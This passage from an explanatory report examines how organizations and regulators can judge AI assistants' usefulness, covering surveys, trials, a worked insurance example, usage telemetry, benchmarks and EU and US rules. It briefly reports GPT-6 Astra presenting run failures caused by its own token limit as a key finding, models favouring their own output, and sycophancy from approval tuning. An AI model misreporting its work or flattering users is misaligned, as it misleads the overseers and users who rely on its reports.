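The evidence on harm to colleagues is more mixed. *Vibe Coding* cites team records in which code review time rose by 441%. But Wittig and colleagues found three results on the time until a code change was reviewed or approved: one significant increase, one significant decrease and one with no significant change. None of these studies collected code authors' estimates of the extra work for their reviewers.

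### Social pressure and products tuned for approval

Social pressure may have inflated employees' reports of how useful AI is, but none of the eight cases compared what staff told their employer with what they said in private. Employees have reasons to exaggerate, such as keeping a license or pleasing a manager. The system administrators also said their organizations now expected work that used to take months in a fraction of the time, which makes it harder to admit that AI isn't helping. The economists in METR's first trial had money at stake for accurate predictions and still made larger errors than the developers, so people can be far too optimistic without any pressure to exaggerate.

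There is stronger evidence that tuning a product for approval can make people's ratings less reliable. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated sycophantic advice more highly. The ChatGPT update is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. No comparable evidence links approval training to the errors made by METR's developers or the office workers.

The same problem could affect education. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues that students may reward features that weaken learning, such as immediate answers that leave no time to reflect. The Turkish trial only partly supports this, because students' beliefs correctly favored the chatbot that gave hints over the one that gave answers.

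### Should impressions count as evidence?

One position is that users' impressions should not count as evidence of performance. The errors of the developers in METR's study and the uninformative answers of individual doctors in San Francisco support this position. A manager who ignored users' impressions would avoid buying a tool that only seemed useful.

But she would also discard useful information. The same doctors were right as a group, and only they can report how exhausted they are. Objective records have faults too, as Microsoft's measure of email time shows. A company that counts only what its software records will miss any other benefits.

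A more moderate position is that impressions are useful once someone has calibrated them against measured results. METR calls surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. It recommends defining the gain more carefully and asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work. Managers may be less attached to a particular tool, but they also see less of the work. In METR's first trial, outside experts made larger errors than the people doing the work, which is a reason for caution, although the experts were judging strangers' work rather than their own staff's.

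Calibration can also go out of date. Suppose a company finds that its programmers overestimate the time AI saves them by 39 minutes on a 100-minute task. A year later, a better tool saves 18 minutes and the programmers report saving 30. If the company still subtracts 39, it will conclude that the tool slows them down by 9 minutes. The correction works only if the error stays about the same, and METR's first trial measured it once, with one generation of tools.

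Others think users know things that trials miss. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that enthusiastic developers' refusal to work without AI is a sign of how far the tools have come, not a failure of METR's method. Refusing can mean giving up pay. At METR's rate of $50 an hour, a 20-hour task that one developer withheld would have paid $1,000 without AI, or $100 if AI cut it to two hours. Trials of single tasks can also miss valuable work that wasn't feasible before AI.

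But the refusal doesn't show whether AI would have saved those 18 hours. A higher rate might have changed the decision without changing the tool. People can also prefer a tool that doesn't make them faster. Burelli and colleagues cite an early experiment in which Copilot improved neither completion time nor success rate, but 79% of participants preferred to have it because they considered it a useful starting point.

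Refusal is therefore good evidence that people want the tool and that a trial that leaves them out is incomplete, but it is weak evidence of how much time the tool saves. Calibration is the most defensible of the three positions, provided the company keeps checking the correction and doesn't apply it to outcomes it has never measured.

### Warnings and praise

OpenAI's testers were right to be uneasy about the April 2025 update, but one correct warning doesn't establish a general rule. The argument for giving warnings more weight than praise depends on how likely each is to be wrong and how much harm the error would do.

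Suppose 50 out of every 1,000 updates are harmful, and testers warn about 60% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. They would then warn about 30 harmful updates and 95 harmless ones, so an update with a warning has a 24% chance of being harmful, compared with 5% for all updates. Without a warning, the chance falls to about 2%, which is a much smaller change.

The costs of a mistake also differ. If holding an update for further tests that would reveal any harm costs $1 million, and releasing a harmful update costs $10 million, the company should hold any update with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. Whether a warning from testers justifies holding an update depends on how often they raise false alarms.

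| Harmless updates that draw a warning | Chance that an update with a warning is harmful | Worth holding? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | Yes |
| 28% | 10% | About even |
| 50% | 6% | No |

False alarms can defeat the rule in other ways. Staff who have investigated many harmless updates may stop taking warnings seriously. If any warning can block a release, people may use warnings to fight over unrelated decisions.

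A count of complaints is almost meaningless when a product has a very large number of users. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users complained about any change, OpenAI would receive 50,000 complaints about a good update. To tell whether an update was bad, it would have to compare the complaint rate with the rates for earlier updates, or look for complaints that describe a fault it can reproduce.

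For office software, the harms from the two possible mistakes may be closer to equal. If wrongly canceling a useful assistant does about as much harm as wrongly renewing a useless one, the manager has no reason to give complaints more weight than equally reliable praise.

At Anthropic, an enthusiastic answer can also be a warning, because a researcher who says that a model could replace a colleague is both praising it and reporting a possible danger. The overstated claims about Mythos Preview's research contributions were partly false alarms, but checking them probably took little effort compared with the harm of missing a real danger.

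Warnings are also useless for harms that users can't notice. A patient who doesn't know that a chatbot missed an emergency can't warn anyone about it, and neither can a programmer who can't see a security flaw. If 5% of updates are harmful, and testers warn about 10% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones, an update with a warning has the same 5% chance of being harmful as one without.

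## Evidence that organizations and regulators can use

The best way for a company to learn whether staff feel comfortable with an assistant, or why they stopped using it, is to ask them. If a decision depends on productivity, the company needs to compare work done with and without the assistant. To judge reliability, someone has to grade a random sample of the assistant's output, including output that nobody complained about.

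Safety is harder to judge because a random sample can easily miss rare harm. If graders check 300 letters and find nothing dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (a common rule of thumb estimates this upper limit by dividing three by the number checked). An office that sends 48,000 letters a month could be sending up to 480 dangerous ones. Adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke failures, finds such problems more quickly. It shows what can go wrong but not how often, so the company also needs to record incidents after release. That record will still omit harm that nobody notices.

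### An invented rollout for 400 staff

Suppose an insurance company has 400 caseworkers who answer complaints by letter. The company is considering an AI assistant that costs $200 per person per month, including usage charges, training and support. An hour of staff time costs $40, so the assistant has to save each caseworker five hours a month, or 15 minutes per working day, to pay for itself.

Before anyone gets access to the assistant, the company writes down how long the trial will last, which outcome will decide it and what result would justify buying. It chooses total staff time per complaint as the outcome, including the time colleagues spend checking the letter and any further work if the customer writes back within 30 days. If the company instead looked at ten unrelated outcomes afterwards, there would be a 40% chance that at least one looked statistically significant even if the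 assistant had no effect.

The company randomly picks 200 caseworkers to start now, and the others wait three months. It compares everyone who was offered access with everyone who waited, because excluding people who never opened the assistant would leave mostly enthusiasts in the first group. It also asks those with access to estimate their savings.

| Minutes per complaint | Waiting | With access | Difference |
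|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker's own time | 50 | 46 | −4 |
| Colleagues' checking | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Rework | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Total | 60 | 58 | −2 |

Each caseworker handles six complaints a day, so the assistant saves her 24 minutes a day but saves the company only 12. Caseworkers estimate the saving at 30 minutes.

| | Staff estimate | Caseworkers' own time | All staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving per working day | 30 minutes | 24 minutes | 12 minutes |
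| Value per person per month | $400 | $320 | $160 |
| Value minus the $200 cost | +$200 | +$120 | −$40 |
| Result for 400 staff over a year | +$960,000 | +$576,000 | −$192,000 |

The caseworkers misjudged their own time by only six minutes, and correcting for that error would still leave a profit. The decision changes only when the company counts checking and rework, which the caseworkers had no good way of estimating.

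Price matters as much as the measurement. At $30 a month, the assistant would pay for itself by saving just over two minutes a day, and buying it would be worthwhile in every column. The calculation also depends on the company being able to use the time. If caseworkers save 12 minutes in intervals too short to handle another complaint, those minutes are worth less than $40 an hour.

The trial's result is also uncertain. If caseworkers' average times have a standard deviation of 8 minutes per complaint, the 95% confidence interval for the total saving is about 3 to 21 minutes a day. An overall saving of 30 minutes is outside that range, but the company could still make a small profit. It could reasonably ask the supplier for a price below $160, or extend the trial.

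If teammates share drafts, the waiting group may benefit from the assistant too, which would hide part of its effect. Randomizing whole teams avoids this but makes the estimate less precise, because teammates tend to resemble one another. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates, the interval would be about 38% wider and would include zero.

Graders should score the letters without knowing which group wrote them, although the assistant's style may reveal the source of some. Suppose they find serious errors in 6 of 300 letters from the waiting group and 12 of 300 from the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, but if it is real, it would mean 960 more faulty letters a month. The company would need to grade about 1,100 letters from each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size.

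The company can use the trial to interpret later surveys. If caseworkers report saving 40 minutes next year, it could subtract the earlier six-minute gap to get 34, or scale the estimate by 24/30 to get 32. One trial can't show which correction is right. After subtracting 12 minutes for checking and rework, the company would have 20 to 22 minutes left, enough to justify the price if neither the errors nor the extra work had changed. The company can test part of this at the next major upgrade by giving a random half of the staff the new version first.

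### When people refuse a control group

The insurance company could easily keep a control group because nobody yet depended on the assistant. METR could not maintain its control group once developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and a company that bought licenses two years ago would probably have the same problem.

As an alternative, METR has considered a shorter, more intense experiment, possibly with higher pay. Caseworkers who would refuse to give up the assistant for three months might give it up for two days in return for a bonus. But a two-day trial would miss complaints that come back after three weeks. People who are out of practice at working without the assistant may also be unusually slow at first, which would make the assistant look better than it is. METR notes that trials may become more expensive as AI improves, because doing tasks without it will take more and more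 extra effort.

With fixed tasks, everyone gets the same complaints to answer, so nobody can hold back the ones they would hate to do by hand. But the company has to choose the complaints, and it could easily choose ones that suit the assistant. A company can also randomize people instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. METR points out that this reduces the selection of tasks but worsens the selection of people, since those who like AI most have more reason to drop out. This design is also less able to detect an effect.

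Staggered access only requires people to wait, so it suits a new tool or an upgrade. The comparison ends when the last group gets access, so it is a poor way to detect slow effects such as loss of skill. Staff who know their turn is coming may also postpone the work they expect the assistant to help with.

If everyone already has the assistant, the company can randomly offer training and encouragement to half the staff. Suppose this raises regular use from 50% to 70%, and average time per complaint falls by 0.6 minutes. If training affects time only by increasing use, the whole fall comes from the extra 20% of staff who use the assistant regularly, so it saves them 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3 minutes per complaint.

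Dividing by 0.2 also makes the uncertainty five times as large. With 400 staff, the estimate would be 3 minutes plus or minus about 8, which is too imprecise to guide a decision. Encouragement designs therefore need thousands of people or training that changes behavior a lot. The result also applies only to people the training persuaded, and it will be wrong if the training teaches them something else, such as how to write shorter letters.

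### Better survey questions

All organizations will probably run a survey, and some will have no other evidence. METR mainly advises asking about value and defining it, because task substitution can inflate reports of speed. In one of its examples, an academic spends a tenth of her week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. She could truthfully report a 3.9-fold speedup, even if the website adds little to her research.

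METR instead asked people how long they would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's. Another version of the question was how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them. People find value harder to judge than speed, and different versions make sense to different people, so it is worth asking more than one.

A survey's answer options can exclude some experiences. The lowest option in the UK government's Copilot survey, the source of the 26 minutes, was "none or less than 5 minutes", so nobody could report losing time by using Copilot. The insurance company could ask how the assistant changed the time spent on complaints last week, with answers in ten-minute steps from an hour longer to an hour shorter.

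For surveys about dangerous capabilities, such as Anthropic's, METR recommends neutral wording, finer answer options, larger samples, and a description of what access respondents had to the model and for how long.

METR's suggestion to question managers makes sense at the insurance company, because managers see the letters that come back and know about some costs that caseworkers miss. The managers should answer before they see the caseworkers' estimates, or the company will learn little from asking both groups.

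METR would also shorten its survey, because many participants complained of fatigue. By far the most common fault in the answers was shares of working time that added up to at least 150%. METR wants to survey the same people again to compare their forecasts with what they later report. A bolder suggestion is to ask people how much money they would accept to give up AI for a month, and then take it away from some of them. That would give respondents a reason to answer carefully, and those who lost access could serve as a small comparison group.

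### Misleading usage records

Telemetry doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but staff can change what it records. Many companies have tracked tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, which suppliers often charge for. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon employees ran an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard of token use. Some employees told 404 Media that they had cheated, one of them after managers complained about too little AI use.

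Amazon closed the leaderboard, announcing that it had achieved its aim of encouraging people to use AI, but several employees suspected that the real reasons were the cheating and the cost. According to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, Amazon also said that a group of employees had created the leaderboard and that it was never an official tool. Even an unofficial ranking apparently distorted the data.

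Fear of looking idle, like ambition, can lead employees to inflate their AI use. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes a Microsoft engineer who inflated token use to avoid appearing near the bottom of internal dashboards. Some of the company's vice presidents ranked in the top 20 for token use, despite rarely writing code and often spending most of the day in meetings. Token counts can't show whether they were using AI for something valuable.

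Usage figures don't measure benefit, even when nobody inflates them. Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in the first four months, and its chief operating officer said this had not led to a measurable increase in projects or productivity, according to The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026). A manager who judged the program by token use would have called it a great success. The money may not have been wasted, since a large company can fail to detect a real gain.

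Amazon has since moved to a measure called "normalised deployments", which heise online describes as how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. This should be harder to inflate with trivial tasks, but it still measures use, so it counts a developer as a success even if they would have written the same code just as quickly by hand. A company that wants accurate logs should record finished work, avoid ranking staff by the results, and occasionally watch someone work to check the log against what they did.

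### Grading models on an organization's own work

Suppliers often cite benchmark scores, which don't depend on users' impressions. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. For its October 2026 assessment, its staff also gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

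In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), models had to meet the same standards as employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that they also scored similarly on the index, with 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable. On software engineering alone, Fable scored higher, with 167 to Astra's 164.

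*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports results from November in which the two models were roughly tied on the index. On Epoch's work, however, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. A manager choosing by the index would have had no reason to prefer either model. None of the six models tested met Epoch's employee standard on any task.

A score of 65% can still leave a person with more than a third of the work to do. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone reading a fluent summary of the experiment might have missed the error, and an expert who noticed it would have had to redo much of the experiment.

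Small differences in an average score can also mean large differences in how much work is usable. Suppose a report is acceptable only if it passes ten checks, and a model's chance of passing each is independent of the others. A model that passes 65% of checks would produce an acceptable report about 1% of the time, and one that passes 82% about 14% of the time. Real errors tend to occur together, which would raise both figures, but someone would still have to review nearly every report.

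Epoch's assessment covers only a few tasks at one employer, so the 17-point gap might shrink or reverse at an insurance company. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks keeps the test useful for comparing models, but the average then doesn't measure the share of Epoch's work that AI can do.

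The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to freelance projects, with human evaluators comparing the AI's work to a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best AI agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Brand and Burnham (2026) caution in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that projects like these are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job.

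An organization can copy the method with 20 or 30 of its own past tasks. It should use human graders, at least for a sample, because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

### What the rules require

Regulators mostly ask whether an AI system could cause harm, not whether it saves time. The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest obligations on high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or grades exams. An assistant that decided who could get health insurance would also count as high-risk, but one that drafts complaint letters usually would not.

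Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations using a system, to monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it poses a risk, they must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyze performance data throughout the system's life, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. Article 9 requires providers to test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, as the insurance company did in its trial.

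Most of these obligations do not apply yet. An amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026 (Cooley, 2026) and delayed the obligations for high-risk systems (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 for those built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before the requirements began. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the Act's risk-based approach as unchanged.

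User feedback can inform the provider's monitoring through deployers' reports, but those reports can't replace the monitoring, because the provider has to assess whether the system still meets requirements such as accuracy. The provision on automation bias is weaker, because someone can know about the bias and still approve a wrong draft. A better test would be to add 50 letters with known errors to the caseworkers' queue, count how many they correct, and stop the uncorrected ones before they go out.

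In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The required practices include testing before deployment, monitoring afterwards, and seeking feedback from users and the public. An agency can support its claims about expected benefits with metrics or qualitative analysis, so favorable staff reports could support those claims, but they would not satisfy the testing requirement. An agency's chief AI officer can waive individual practices by giving written reasons.

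The US Food and Drug Administration asked for public comments in September 2025 on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use, including how to detect when it declines. The request created no new obligations. Manufacturers must already report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, but these reports rarely capture errors that nobody connects with the device. Software that only drafts clinical notes generally doesn't count as a medical device, so a hospital buying an ambient scribe can't assume that the agency has checked it.

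US regulators address users' impressions most explicitly in advertising. The Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides advise that a seller who advertises with customers' praise needs the same evidence it would need to make the claims itself, and that the praise is not scientific evidence. A supplier therefore can't support a claim that its product saves time just by quoting satisfied customers.

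The UK government's guidance on impact evaluation comes closest to addressing whether a tool is beneficial. But it is written for public bodies, which face no penalty for ignoring it, so a department can still publish an average of its staff's estimates of how much a tool helps.

### The cost of better evidence

Better evidence takes time and money, and sometimes isn't worth gathering. Suppose that before any trial, the insurance company thinks the assistant is equally likely to earn $960,000 a year or lose $192,000. Grading and analysis would cost $40,000. If the assistant is profitable, making 200 people wait three months for it costs another $120,000 in lost benefit. If it is unprofitable, the company loses $24,000 during the trial and then cancels.

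| Expected result | 400 staff, one year | 400 staff, two years | 40 staff, two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy for everyone now | +$384,000 | +$768,000 | +$76,800 |
| Run the trial first | +$368,000 | +$848,000 | +$48,800 |

The trial is worth running only if the decision will stand for more than about a year. This limits the trial's usefulness when suppliers replace their models every few months. These figures also overstate the trial's value, because they assume that it always gives the right answer.

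A company with 40 staff would lose money by running the same trial, because grading and analysis cost about the same regardless of company size. With 20 people in each group, the estimated daily time saving would also be uncertain by about 30 minutes in either direction, which is too imprecise to reliably distinguish a useless assistant from an excellent one. Such a company might do better to subscribe month by month, grade a few dozen outputs, and ask the supplier for results from similar customers.

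Regulators can shift some of the burden of testing to suppliers, who can spread the cost of a trial over thousands of customers. The AI Act partly does this by placing more obligations on providers than on deployers, and it allows small providers to submit simplified technical documentation. But suppliers have a stake in the result, and results from one customer may not apply to another, as the uneven use of Copilot across 66 firms suggests. If a regulator required a randomized trial for every office tool, large suppliers could afford it most easily, and some useful tools from small suppliers would never reach the market.

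The case for requiring a trial is much stronger when a health service offers a chatbot to patients, who can't easily recognize a dangerous answer or switch to another product next month. A trial need not cause a long delay. The Oxford team recruited its participants in about three months, but the results didn't appear in a journal until 2026, when the models were out of date. A health regulator could require the supplier to submit results as soon as a trial ends, and to run a smaller trial whenever it changes the model.
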